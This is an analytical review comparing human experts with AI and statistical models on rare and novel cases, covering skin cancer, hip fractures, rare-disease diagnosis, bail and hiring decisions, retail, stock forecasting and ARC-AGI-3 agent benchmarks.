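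The dermatologists also led the average algorithm by 34 points on squamous cell carcinoma, which was in the training set. This was larger than their lead on the unseen classes, so a clinic with an average algorithm may have more reason to defer to dermatologists on a disease in the training set than on one absent from it. The best three algorithms closed the gap on squamous cell carcinoma but not the gap on unseen classes, which suggests that a better classifier can close the first gap but not the second.

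### Rare tumours in a realistic mix of lesions

The contest dates from 2019, and its unseen classes were mostly ordinary conditions. *Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings* (Anriot, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a mix that included rare and atypical tumours. Luc Thomas, one of the researchers, says in HMP Global Learning Network's *Experienced Dermatologists Continue to Outperform Artificial Intelligence in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* that earlier contests between doctors and machines were unfair to the doctors. Many covered only moles and melanomas, whereas a real patient may have any of dozens of kinds of lesion, including rare ones such as Merkel cell tumours.

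The researchers used 1,117 cases from an existing test for students and doctors. Each case had a magnified picture, at least one ordinary photograph, and facts about the patient and the lesion's history. The 652 physicians ranged from beginners to specialists, and their median age was 33. They and three AI systems sorted the lesions into nine diagnostic categories. The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* gives the results:

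| Who decided | Accuracy | Lead over the best model |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with more than ten years' experience | 74.2% | +2.0 points |
| PanDerm, magnified pictures only | 72.2% | – |
| PanDerm, with photographs and patient facts | 66.3% | −5.9 points |
| All physicians | 65.9% | −6.3 points |
| Physicians with less than a year's experience | 59.1% | −13.1 points |
| Older neural network | 56.7% | −15.5 points |

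PanDerm, a foundation model trained on about two million images, matched physicians with three to ten years' experience. Whether deferral would help therefore depends mostly on which physicians are available. The gap between beginners and experts (15 points) is far larger than the gap between experts and the model.

These accuracies are averages over common and rare lesions, so they don't show how far ahead the experts were on the rare ones. An overall lead of 2 points could mean 2 points on every type of lesion, or 20 points on the rarest tenth of the lesions and a tie on the rest. In the second case, deferring only that tenth to the experts would gain as many correct answers as deferring everything.

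There are some reasons to expect the second pattern. PanDerm's developers acknowledge in *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* that they had tested it on about 200 of more than 1,000 skin conditions, including few rare genetic disorders. In *The art of diagnosing rare skin tumors*, Vollmer, Winkler and colleagues looked only at rare tumours and found that a neural network diagnosed them poorly. When dermatologists saw the network's answers, their sensitivity rose slightly, to 81.3%, but their specificity fell to 64.0%. Accuracy was highest when the dermatologists had the full clinical context.

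Thomas doubts that more training images will close the gap soon, because images with confirmed diagnoses are expensive to collect and doctors keep revising how they classify diseases. Much of PanDerm's training used images without diagnoses, so the expense is less of an obstacle for common lesions than for rare tumours, which are hard to photograph in large numbers with or without a diagnosis.

### Why the model did better at separating benign from malignant

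The ranking changed when the question was only whether a lesion was malignant. PanDerm's balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 0.82, compared with 0.65 for the physicians. A model that mistakes one cancer for another gets the nine-category diagnosis wrong but still correctly classifies the lesion as malignant. PanDerm was apparently better at telling malignant lesions from benign ones than at identifying the specific disease.

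Most of PanDerm's lead came from specificity: it correctly identified 94% of the benign lesions as benign, compared with 65% for the physicians. McNulty (2026), in *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis*, explains that the physicians accepted false alarms to avoid missing cancers. This fits the most experienced physicians, who caught more cancers than anyone else, but it fits the whole group less well, because the balanced accuracies imply that the physicians caught about 65% of cancers and PanDerm about 70%. A different threshold wouldn't fully explain the lead, because PanDerm also had a higher AUC (0.91, compared with 0.78 for the physicians' combined judgement).

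A clinic that only needs to decide whether to take a biopsy may therefore do better with the model than with most doctors, and a pathologist can name the tumour afterwards. The experts' advantage in naming lesions matters more when doctors choose the treatment based on that name, without a biopsy.

Giving PanDerm the ordinary photographs and the patient's details lowered its accuracy by almost 6 points, although such information normally helps doctors. Anriot and colleagues suspect a domain shift, because the model had trained on close-up photographs and the test photographs were taken from further away, with more in the frame. The extra information was itself a novel input. Hospitals that try to erase a doctor's advantage by giving the model more information could have the same problem, unless the model has trained on that information as the hospital records it.

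Many of the cancers that both versions of PanDerm missed were on the palms, soles or nails. The researchers note that public training sets may contain too few melanomas from these sites. The German dermatologists described earlier also did much better than the model they were compared with on palms and soles, and DERM's makers exclude those sites. Whoever takes the picture knows which part of the body it shows, so a clinic can send lesions from these sites to a dermatologist without a novelty detector.

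### Familiar injuries in unusual bones

A case can also be rare because a common problem occurs in an unusual patient. *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022) tested a model for detecting hip fractures that was trained on 45,786 X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. On 400 other X-rays, half of them with fractures, the model had an AUC of 0.994, compared with 0.969 for five radiologists. It detected more fractures and raised fewer false alarms than any of the 13 doctors in the study.

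A radiologist then looked for patterns in the model's ten mistakes. Abnormal bones appeared more often than expected, so the researchers searched all 400 X-rays and found six that showed either a badly deformed hip joint or Paget's disease, which disturbs the structure of bone. The model was wrong on three of the six, an error rate of 50%, compared with 2.5% overall.

With only six cases, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 88%. The article also gives no error rate for radiologists on the same six, so the audit shows that the model's accuracy dropped, but not that humans did better. Deformed bones might confuse a radiologist too, although a specialist in bones and joints will have seen Paget's disease many times. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues argue that the small numbers are acceptable because an audit is meant to find possible dangers, not to measure them.

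Another mistake is harder to explain by rarity. The model missed a fracture in which the broken parts had clearly moved apart, an injury the researchers say people find easy. Maps of the image areas that influenced the model suggested that it relied on Shenton's line, a smooth curve along the inside of the hip that a fracture usually breaks. In this X-ray, the displaced pieces happened to form what looked like an unbroken curve. This explanation is a guess from a single case, but it illustrates how an input could mislead a model without looking strange as a whole, so a novelty detector might not flag it.

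The comparison with the radiologists was also less one-sided than the AUCs suggest. A doctor who sees an abnormal hip on an X-ray can order a CT scan, and the radiologists in the study could answer "likely fracture, needs further imaging". The main scoring counted this answer as not finding a fracture, because the researchers wanted to know how often the model would save a second scan. When they counted all such doubtful answers as fractures instead, the radiologists' AUC rose to 0.985.

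The researchers had already kept one kind of unusual X-ray away from the model by using other programs to detect metal implants and remove those images from the data. Rules like this work for exceptions that people anticipate, and an audit can identify more. For example, a hospital could send X-rays of patients with known Paget's disease straight to a radiologist.

Algorithms in the 2019 skin contest also did worse on unusual versions of common conditions. The best 25 recognised 83% of moles with brown pigment but 35% of those without it, and 71% of melanomas with pigment but 46% of those without. Both diseases were in the training set, so a detector for new diseases would not be expected to flag these cases. Combalia and colleagues don't give separate results for dermatologists on these lesions, and melanomas without pigment may well be hard for dermatologists too.

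### Rare diseases in written records

Many rare diseases affect several organs, and doctors diagnose them from a patient's history and test results rather than from an image. There are more than 7,000 rare diseases, and patients wait four to eight years on average for a diagnosis, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Few doctors can know them all, so these are the cases where a model most plausibly has more experience than a doctor.

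*A phenotype-based AI pipeline outperforms human experts in differentially diagnosing rare diseases* describes a test of PhenoBrain, a program that diagnoses patients from the symptoms and signs in their hospital records. Fifty physicians and an early version of ChatGPT diagnosed the same patients. The table gives the share of cases in which each one's first suggestion was right.

| Department | PhenoBrain | Physicians | ChatGPT | Physicians' lead over PhenoBrain |
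|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paediatrics | 73.3% | 53.3% | 40.0% | −20.0 points |
| Neurology | 60.0% | 53.3% | 6.7% | −6.7 points |
| Nephrology | 53.3% | 11.7% | 13.3% | −41.6 points |
| Cardiology | 20.0% | 53.3% | 46.7% | +33.3 points |
| Haematology | 40.0% | 31.7% | 13.3% | −8.3 points |
| Average | 49.3% | 40.7% | 24.0% | −8.6 points |

The average lead is uncertain because the margins of error overlap. The differences between departments are more useful for deciding whether to defer. A hospital that sent all its rare-disease cases to physicians would gain a lot in cardiology but lose more in nephrology, and it couldn't predict either result from rarity alone.

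Senior physicians did not do measurably better than junior ones on the test, but ten years' experience added 15 points with skin lesions. This may be because a dermatologist sees thousands of lesions in ten years, while even a senior kidney specialist may never have seen a patient with a particular inherited disease.

PhenoBrain's list of ten possible diseases included the right one in 81.3% of cases. The physicians' longer lists included it in only 48.1%, or 52.4% when they could use outside help. The physicians seem to have failed mostly because they never thought of the disease, not because they ranked it too low. A list of ten from the program could therefore be more useful to a physician than an unexplained referral.

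Nguyen and colleagues pooled 15 studies of language models, covering 39,529 cases, and found that the first suggestion was right in 43.3% of them. Models working alone averaged 35.4%, and systems with extra training, a search tool or several steps of checking averaged 52.5%. These figures are not comparable with the physicians' 40.7%, because the patients were different and the review makes no pooled comparison with doctors. Most of the systems also used models from 2024 or early 2025, which are well behind current ones.

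Accuracy tended to be lower on sets of cases with more ultra-rare diseases, meaning those that affect fewer than one person in a million:

| Set of cases | Share of diseases that are ultra-rare | Accuracy of language models without extra tools |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese Rare Disease List | 1.7% | 64.5% |
| RareBench | 29.3% | 14.6–46.0% |
| MAC Medline | 30.1% | 16.2–19.7% |
| Phenopacket Store | 52.8% | 15.4–23.6% |

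A language model has no fixed list of labels and can name any disease, but it is less likely to name one it has read very little about. Extra training on particular diseases can make this worse. One system in the review, MINT, was right in 47.6% of cases when the disease was in its extra training data and 7.0% when it wasn't. A model that looked up information instead scored 13.8% on the diseases that MINT hadn't trained on. Lookup also helped another system, RareSeek, which scored 41.4% on the Phenopacket Store when it could consult a database of rare diseases, about twice the score of most models. Diseases absent from training may therefore be a smaller problem for a system that can consult a reference work, as doctors do.

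*Cracking the code* (Sendtner, Muecke and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to favour the doctors. It followed 100 undiagnosed patients at the University Hospital in Bonn. A conference of rare-disease specialists discussed each patient, and the researchers then gave the same information to Isabel, a diagnostic program older than today's language models. For 66 patients, Isabel's first ten suggestions included nothing the conference had proposed.

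But the researchers couldn't find out what most of the patients actually had. They treated the conference's opinion as the correct answer, so Isabel could not outscore the specialists. The study therefore measures agreement between Isabel and the specialists, and can't show who was right when they disagreed. Its finding about the input is more useful, because Isabel received the patients' own long lists of symptoms, many of them probably irrelevant, whereas most successful tests of such programs have used case reports from which a clinician had already removed irrelevant details.

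### Published cases as test questions

Much of the evidence on how well models diagnose rare diseases comes from published cases. A language model may have read these cases and their diagnoses during training, a problem called contamination. Nguyen and colleagues judged the risk of this to be high for 18 of the 19 results they pooled. The exception was a system of cooperating models tested on MAC Medline, a set of case reports published after 2022. It scored 34.1%, compared with an average of 52.5% for systems with comparable aids.

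Contamination would produce that gap, but so might the greater variety of diseases in MAC Medline. Nearly every case in it concerns a different disease, while other sets contain several patients with each disease. MAC Medline and RareBench have about the same share of ultra-rare diseases, so a difference in that share doesn't explain the lower scores. Nobody has yet separated the effect of memorised cases from that of greater variety.

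*A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models' diagnoses on 360 teaching cases from Eurorad, a public website for radiologists, with their diagnoses on 360 cases that a Chinese hospital had never put online. Radiologists graded each model's list of diagnoses from 0 to 3, giving less credit when the correct one was lower on the list. Every model averaged below 1.5 on both sets.

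On the teaching cases, nine of the ten models scored higher on rare diseases than on common ones when they had only the patient's history. With pictures, all ten did. It would be odd for rare diseases to be easier in general. On the hospital's cases the pattern mostly reversed with the history alone, and seven models did better on common diseases. Two of the stronger models show how much the input mattered:

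| Cases and input | o3: rare / common | Gemini 2.5 Flash: rare / common |
|---|---|---|
| Public, history only | 0.60 / 0.37 | 0.62 / 0.43 |
| Public, with pictures | 1.26 / 1.04 | 1.04 / 0.84 |
| Private, history only | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.32 / 0.56 |
| Private, with pictures | 1.15 / 0.76 | 1.20 / 0.76 |

In the last row, the models did better on the hospital's rare diseases than on its common ones. Memorisation can't easily explain this, because the models are unlikely to have seen the hospital's pictures. All four commercial models in the study followed this pattern. Some rare diseases may have a distinctive appearance that a model can learn from textbooks. However, the hospital set had only 31 rare cases, and the two sets used different official lists to define rare diseases.

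A radiologist had also done part of the diagnosis for the models by picking the informative images out of the hundreds in a scan. When the models received the whole scan as a sequence of frames, most of them did worse, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell from 0.79 to 0.54 over all the hospital's cases. No radiologist took the test, so we can't tell from the scores whether one would have beaten the models.

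Contamination inflates a score only when the model remembers the answer to a particular case. Knowledge gained from reading about the disease is legitimate for models and doctors alike, and they can use it again with the next patient. The selection of cases may be harder to fix. Case reports exist because somebody eventually made the diagnosis, so tests built from them leave out the patients whom nobody could diagnose. Their authors also include the details that turned out to matter, which does some of the doctor's work for the model.

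### Which rare cases to send to a specialist

Specialists most clearly outperform models on conditions that are common in their clinics but missing from the model's training data, such as the scars and rashes in the 2019 contest. These gaps are also the easiest for developers to fix, because there are plenty of patients to photograph. Until they do, the clinic can list the conditions, body sites and patient histories that the model doesn't cover and always send those cases to a person. Automatic detection of conditions missing from training worked too poorly in the contest to rely on.

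Specialists probably also outperform AI models on rare tumours and unusual forms of common diseases, but the evidence is thinner. On a mix of cases that included such lesions, experts with more than ten years' experience did slightly better than AI, and most other doctors did worse. A rule that sends a strange mole to whichever doctor is on duty could therefore easily make the diagnosis worse. The doctor also has to notice the rare disease, and people often miss things they seldom see.

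When a patient has a rare but well-described disease that affects the whole body, a model is often better than a doctor at suggesting possible diagnoses. Passing the case to a doctor and discarding the model's answer would waste the model's main strength, its knowledge of thousands of diseases the doctor has never seen. The doctor can examine the patient and order the test that distinguishes between the possible diagnoses, which the model can't do.

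Neither doctors nor models have been shown to reliably diagnose ultra-rare diseases from a description alone. More information may help more than switching from one to the other. In one study that Nguyen and colleagues reviewed, a system called DeepRare was right in 57.2% of cases from symptoms and signs, and in 69.1% when it also had the patient's genetic sequence.

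## Human exceptions to statistical predictions in courts, hiring, retail and finance

Psychologists were debating when to overrule a formula long before novelty detectors existed. Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) describes a man who has broken his leg, though a formula predicts that he will go to the cinema. A novelty detector would not help here, because the man's recorded habits look ordinary and the broken leg is not among the formula's inputs.

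Some of Meehl's contemporaries wanted experts to have much more freedom to overrule formulas. Gordon Allport argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes offend again, it doesn't follow that a particular one has an 80% chance of doing so. Taken literally, his argument would make every case an exception. Meehl's broken-leg exception is narrower, because an observer can be sure that the leg is broken, and that fact almost settles the outcome. According to the encyclopedia article *Paul Meehl*, Meehl thought that mental health professionals rarely have information that clear.

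### Too many exceptions

In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl replied to people who used the broken leg to defend expert discretion. They argued that people see too many exceptions, so experts who are free to overrule a formula introduce more errors than they correct. Dawes, Faust and Meehl thought that experts who made fewer exceptions might beat the formula, but that nobody had tested this properly.

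Experts can improve on a formula's accuracy by overruling it in a few clear cases, but reduce accuracy if they overrule it more often. Suppose a formula makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions and an expert overrules 50 of them for very good reasons. If 40 of these changes are right and 10 are wrong, the expert gains 30 correct predictions. The expert then overrules another 150 on weaker grounds and is right about 50 of them. These changes lose 100 correct predictions and gain 50, so the expert ends up with 20 fewer correct predictions than the formula. With yes-or-no predictions, overruling improves accuracy only if more than half of the changes are right.

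Meehl reported in a 1996 preface that no more than 5% of 136 studies had found experts' informal judgment more accurate than a statistical method (quoted in Pollock, *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*). Most such studies compare the two over a whole set of cases, not on the unusual ones alone. Field studies of people who overrule algorithms at work come closer to testing judgment on unusual cases.

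### Judges who overrule a risk score

Bail judges in one large mid-Atlantic US city have the narrow legal task of releasing most defendants before trial while keeping misconduct, meaning missed court dates and new arrests, low. A program scores each defendant's risk and recommends release or detention. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 of these cases, which 62 judges decided between 2016 and 2020. The judges overruled 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

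A judge may overrule the program out of leniency, without disagreeing about who is risky. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the program at the same release rate. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the 85% with the lowest risk scores had been released instead. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done, so the researchers estimated it from the results of judges who release nearly everyone. They could do this because the court assigns cases to judges more or less at random.

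About 90% of the judges did worse than the program. On average, their decisions raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. An estimated 69% of judges would have done better by choosing whom to release at random. The other 10% beat the program, probably not by luck, because judges' results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half. Years of experience didn't predict which judges beat the program, although former police officers were less likely to do so.

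The better and weaker judges used the program's inputs in almost the same way, but differed in how they used facts that the program ignored, many of which were in the written report that each judge received. Compared with the better judges, the weaker ones were harder on defendants with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, which are weak predictors of risk, and more lenient towards defendants whom court staff had flagged for reasons that do predict misconduct, such as a threat to others. The weaker judges also overreacted when an unrelated defendant on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime. Their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed.

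Side information therefore made most of these judges less accurate. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the weaker ones gave more to demographic factors such as race. The better judges were also more likely to require supervision or impose drug and alcohol conditions, so some of their lead may come from helping defendants stay out of trouble rather than from predicting who would.

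The study doesn't show whether judges made better exceptions where the program had little data. Angelova and colleagues split their results by race, age, education and severity of charge, and in every group at least 74% of judges did worse than the program. But the city developed the program on its own defendants, so none of these groups was new to it. The judges also chose their own exceptions, and they might do better or worse on cases chosen by a detector. Even so, a court that sent its unusual cases to whichever judge was on duty would be relying on a skill that few of its judges seem to have.

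### Managers who hire against a test

Managers who interview applicants can gather more side information than judges who decide mostly from a written report. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that recruit for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could hire whomever they liked. Introducing the test lengthened recruits' stays by about a quarter. Longer stays matter to the firms because training is expensive and half of the workers who left did so within 99 days.

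The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant and passed over a green one, or hired a red applicant and passed over someone with a better score. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. The more exceptions they made, the worse their recruits did. Among managers at the same site with similar applicants, an exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with recruits staying in the job for 6–7% less time.

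The study was observational, and its data don't include job offers, so some managers may have hired a yellow applicant only because a green one had turned the job down. But some passed-over applicants were hired by the same firm later, which allows a comparison with the people chosen ahead of them. Greens passed over for a red stayed about 14% longer than the red did, and yellows passed over for a red stayed about 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4% longer than the yellow, although that estimate is imprecise. In the firms that measured output, the exceptions did not clearly produce faster workers either.

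Hoffman and colleagues don't compare ordinary applicants with unusual ones, so we can't tell from their study whether managers' exceptions worked better where the test had less data. The setting is also close to ideal for a formula, because the work is uniform and the test's makers could learn from many past recruits. The researchers warn that a manager's judgment may be worth more in complex, highly skilled jobs.

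The medical evidence that Angelova and colleagues review is also mixed. Abaluck and colleagues (2021) found that most departures from the guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, had no measurable justification. Finkelstein and colleagues (2022) found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they know when a guideline doesn't fit.

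### New car parts and unusual companies

The most direct evidence that people make better exceptions where data are scarce comes from a car parts retailer. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020), Kesavan and Kushwaha tested a tool that recommended which products to remove from which stores. For each product, a random group of stores followed the tool, and the rest followed the retailer's merchants, who could keep a product the tool recommended removing.

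Overall, the merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. But they did better than the tool on products in the growth stage, when sales are still rising, and worse on mature and declining products. A growing product usually has a short sales history, and its past sales understate future demand. The merchants may also have had information that the tool lacked. For example, someone who knows that a new car model is selling well can expect its owners to need brake pads in a few years, even if the shop has hardly sold any for that model yet.

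On these results, the retailer should let merchants overrule the tool on growing products and use the tool's decisions for the rest. This is close to novelty-triggered deferral, but with evidence that people do better on the cases they receive. The merchants' advantage might not last if the retailer improved the tool. If that advantage came from knowing which cars were on the road, the retailer could give the tool vehicle registration data and might then need the merchants less.

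Stock analysts also seem to do better on unusual cases. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, trained a model on company reports, industry trends and economic indicators, and it predicted stock returns better than most analysts. The model did better when there was a great deal of public information, while analysts did better on companies in financial distress and on those with many intangible assets, such as patents and brands. The analysts were making their own forecasts, not overruling the model.

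IR Magazine's *From man versus machine to man plus machine*, which covers the same research, adds that analysts did better on small companies whose shares are hard to trade. The summary by Inquire Europe, an investment research institute, says they also stay competitive when the situation is unusual. Many of these companies have less public information for a model to use, so the pattern fits the idea that people are more useful where data are scarce. It doesn't show why, since an analyst may reason better about an unusual company or may simply have spoken to its managers.

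The model's lead over analysts shrank over time as they gained access to "alternative data" (unconventional sources such as satellite images), especially if their employers had built up their own AI. Cao and colleagues also found that combining analysts' forecasts with the model's beat the model alone and produced far fewer extreme errors. The analysts' forecasts must therefore have contained useful information that the model's lacked, even though most analysts were less accurate.

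### When people and the model have the same facts

To test whether people's judgment declines less than a model's on novel cases, researchers have to remove any information that only the people have. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) tested online workers who saw the same facts as a model. In two tasks, the workers read seven facts about a defendant, such as age, race and prior arrests, and predicted whether the defendant would break the terms of pretrial release or reoffend within two years. In a third, they read a short biography and chose the person's profession from five options.

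Liu and colleagues created novel cases by keeping one kind of case out of the training data. They trained the crime models only on defendants aged at least 25 or 26 and tested them on younger ones. The profession model was trained on biographies of at least 281 characters and tested on shorter ones. They tried several ways of dividing the data and chose those that lowered the models' accuracy most, which should have given people a good chance to match it.

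The table shows how people did without any help from the model:

| Task | Familiar cases: people / model | Novel cases: people / model | Human advantage: familiar, novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking release terms | 60.9% / 68.4% | 55.9% / 55.0% | −7.5, +0.9 points |
| Reoffending | 60.0% / 65.5% | 54.5% / 56.1% | −5.5, −1.6 points |
| Profession | 63.5% / 84.1% | 68.4% / 76.6% | −20.6, −8.2 points |

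The models' lead over people shrank in all three tasks. In the crime tasks, people's accuracy fell by about 5 points and the models' by 9 to 13. But half of the test defendants had offended, so a coin toss would have been right 50% of the time, and neither people nor models did much better than that on the younger defendants. A court would gain almost nothing by passing these cases from the model to people like those in the study.

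Other workers learned the task with explanations of the model's predictions, and some also saw its predictions while deciding. On familiar cases, these human-AI teams did worse than the model alone in every task. On novel cases, they still did worse at identifying professions. In the crime tasks, some groups scored slightly higher than the model, but the difference could easily have been chance.

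The gap shrank largely because the model got worse, not because the teams had an advantage. To beat the model, people also had to know which of its predictions to reject. They rejected more of its wrong predictions about young defendants than about older ones, but not enough to clearly outperform it. They agreed with the model more often on the short biographies than on the long ones, although it was less accurate on the short ones.

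Interviews with 15 students from an earlier stage of the project suggest why their exceptions were poor. They tended to overrule the model when its reasons clashed with their intuition. One thought a drug offence was too minor to suggest that a defendant would break the rules. Another couldn't accept that a violent charge predicted good behaviour, although the researchers suggest that people facing serious consequences may be more careful.

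These participants weren't judges, and seven facts on a screen leave little room for expertise, so the study is weak evidence about a dermatologist looking at a strange photograph. In the vision experiments described earlier, people also saw the same pictures as the models, and they did better than the models on strongly blurred ones. People's judgment can hold up better than a model's even when they have no information the model lacks, but that seems to depend on whether they are good at the task to begin with.

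People may also do better by deciding in advance when to trust a model. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, 240 online workers wrote keyword rules that determined which of a model's decisions about toxic comments to accept. When the model had trained on comments from the same community, the combination beat both the model alone and keyword rules alone. When the model had trained on different data, the combination still beat the model alone but did worse than keyword rules alone.

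### A test for side information

Accuracy scores don't show whether a person has information the model lacks or draws better conclusions from the same data. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023), by Rohan Alur, Manish Raghavan, Devavrat Shah and colleagues, describes a way to test for extra information. The test pairs cases whose recorded inputs are identical or nearly so. A model that uses only those inputs has to treat both cases almost alike. If an expert can tell them apart, the expert must be using other information.

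Suppose there are 100 pairs of defendants with identical records. In each pair, one defendant later missed a court date and the other didn't, and a judge had predicted a missed date for only one of them. If the judge knew nothing beyond the record, the prediction would be right in about 50 pairs. If it was right in 62, the judge probably knew something else, because luck would produce a result that good only about 1% of the time.

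The full test works the same way for other kinds of prediction. The researchers swap the expert's predictions within randomly chosen pairs, recalculate the expert's error and repeat this many times. If the swapped predictions are almost always worse than the real ones, the expert's judgments contain information that the recorded inputs lack. If they are usually about as good, the test finds no sign of this side information.

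Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency doctors deciding whether to admit patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. The doctors' decisions contained information that a standard risk score didn't use, even though the score was arguably more accurate than the doctors. Passing the test therefore suggests that the score and the doctor together could do better than the score alone, but it isn't a reason to let the doctor decide without the score.

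Exact pairs are hard to find when the input is an image. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024), Alur, Raghavan and Shah instead group cases that no model in a given class can usefully distinguish, then check whether a person's judgments still predict outcomes within each group. On chest X-rays, they found that human judgment could improve on the models' predictions for nearly 30% of patients. This test can't prove that the person has side information, because a radiologist may be using something in the X-ray that those models don't use.

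Both versions need similar cases with known outcomes, which are scarce when an input is truly novel. A hospital could test whether its doctors use side information on familiar cases, but it would still have to guess whether the same information helps with a new disease. A court also never learns how detained defendants would have behaved if released.

If a person's only advantage over a model is extra information, the advantage disappears when they see only what the model saw. An observer who doesn't know about the broken leg has no reason to doubt the formula. This may also explain why the dermatologists in Seoul who saw only photographs did no better than the program.

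The advantage can also disappear if the model is given the missing fact. A formula that included broken legs as an input would predict the man's evening correctly, provided its data covered enough people with broken legs. A human observer doesn't need those examples, because anyone can work out that a broken leg makes a trip to the cinema difficult. A language model given the same fact would probably reach the same conclusion. But adding facts doesn't always help. The skin model PanDerm became less accurate when it was given the clinical context that usually helps doctors.

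Some side information is also hard to write down. Angelova and colleagues tried to reproduce the better judges' decisions with a formula that used the program's inputs and other facts from the written reports. Misconduct was 1.5 points lower under the better judges than under the program, and the formula accounted for almost none of that difference, although the estimate is rough. So adding those facts to the program might not be enough to replace the better judges.

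## People and AI agents on unfamiliar tasks and road situations

Most of the studies so far asked people and models for a single answer to each case. An AI agent, such as a program that writes software or drives a car, takes a series of actions and can often learn from each before choosing the next. As late as spring 2026, people did much better than AI agents on the best-known test of agents on new tasks. The best models have since overtaken typical people on that test, but people may still do better on tasks where answers can't be checked quickly.

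### Games without instructions

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019 to test how well people and machines solve problems they haven't seen before. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old answers doesn't help.

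More than 400 untrained people tried the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, released in March 2025, and solved about 60% on average. The winning program in that year's ARC competition solved 24%. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the 2026 winner solved 91.25%.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of coloured squares and has a few keys to press or squares to click. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to find out by trying things. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned in the earlier ones.

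The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, tested the games in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) on 486 members of the public in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game, once each. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level, which is what it means by "100% solvable by humans".

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that players finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%) across the 25 public games. All ten players finished the easiest game, but only 2 of 14 finished one of the hardest. The private games, which ARC Prize uses for official scores, are harder still. Some players gave up early, so more persistent people might have finished more games. Even so, if an agent deferred to a randomly chosen tester on one of these games, the tester would probably not finish it.

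The foundation scores a model by how few actions it needs. If the median person who completed a level took h actions and the model took a, the model's score for that level is

(h / a)²,

with a cap slightly above 100%. A model that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, one that needs ten times as many gets 1%, and one that fails the level gets nothing. Later levels count for more. Because h leaves out everyone who failed the level, a model that scores 100% matches the typical successful player, and is well ahead of the typical player.

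### How quickly the human advantage disappeared

When the test launched in March, the best model scored 0.5%. Two newer models still scored below 1% when The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* described their mistakes. In July, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called GPT-5.6's score of 7.8% "scandalous". By September, a model had nearly completed the test. The table shows the scores under two setups. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes between moves. In the other, it also uses its developer's memory features, which preserve its earlier reasoning.

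| Results published | Model | Standard setup | With the developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, using its memory features, needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a model had learned how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as a person or better. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could finish the games.

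Smaller systems have improved too. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an agent that runs an openly available model on a single graphics card, without internet access. It tests guesses about a game's rules in short bursts of moves and records which ones it has confirmed or ruled out. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard.

The second setup is arguably the fairer comparison, because people also remember their reasoning from one move to the next. The choice of setup can also change whether a person should take over. In one game, no leading model got past the first level under the official setup. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and compress its history. Eight of the eleven people who tried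 that game finished it. Handing the game to one of them would have been a good idea under the official setup but a poor one under the second, even with the same model.

Software designed to help models play particular games is less reliable on others. Researchers at Duke University used three of the public games to build such software. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but the score stayed at 0% on a different one. Only 2 of 14 people finished that second game, although at least 10 completed six or more levels. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its agent software raised Claude Opus 5's score from about 30% to 100%, but this was on the easier public games.

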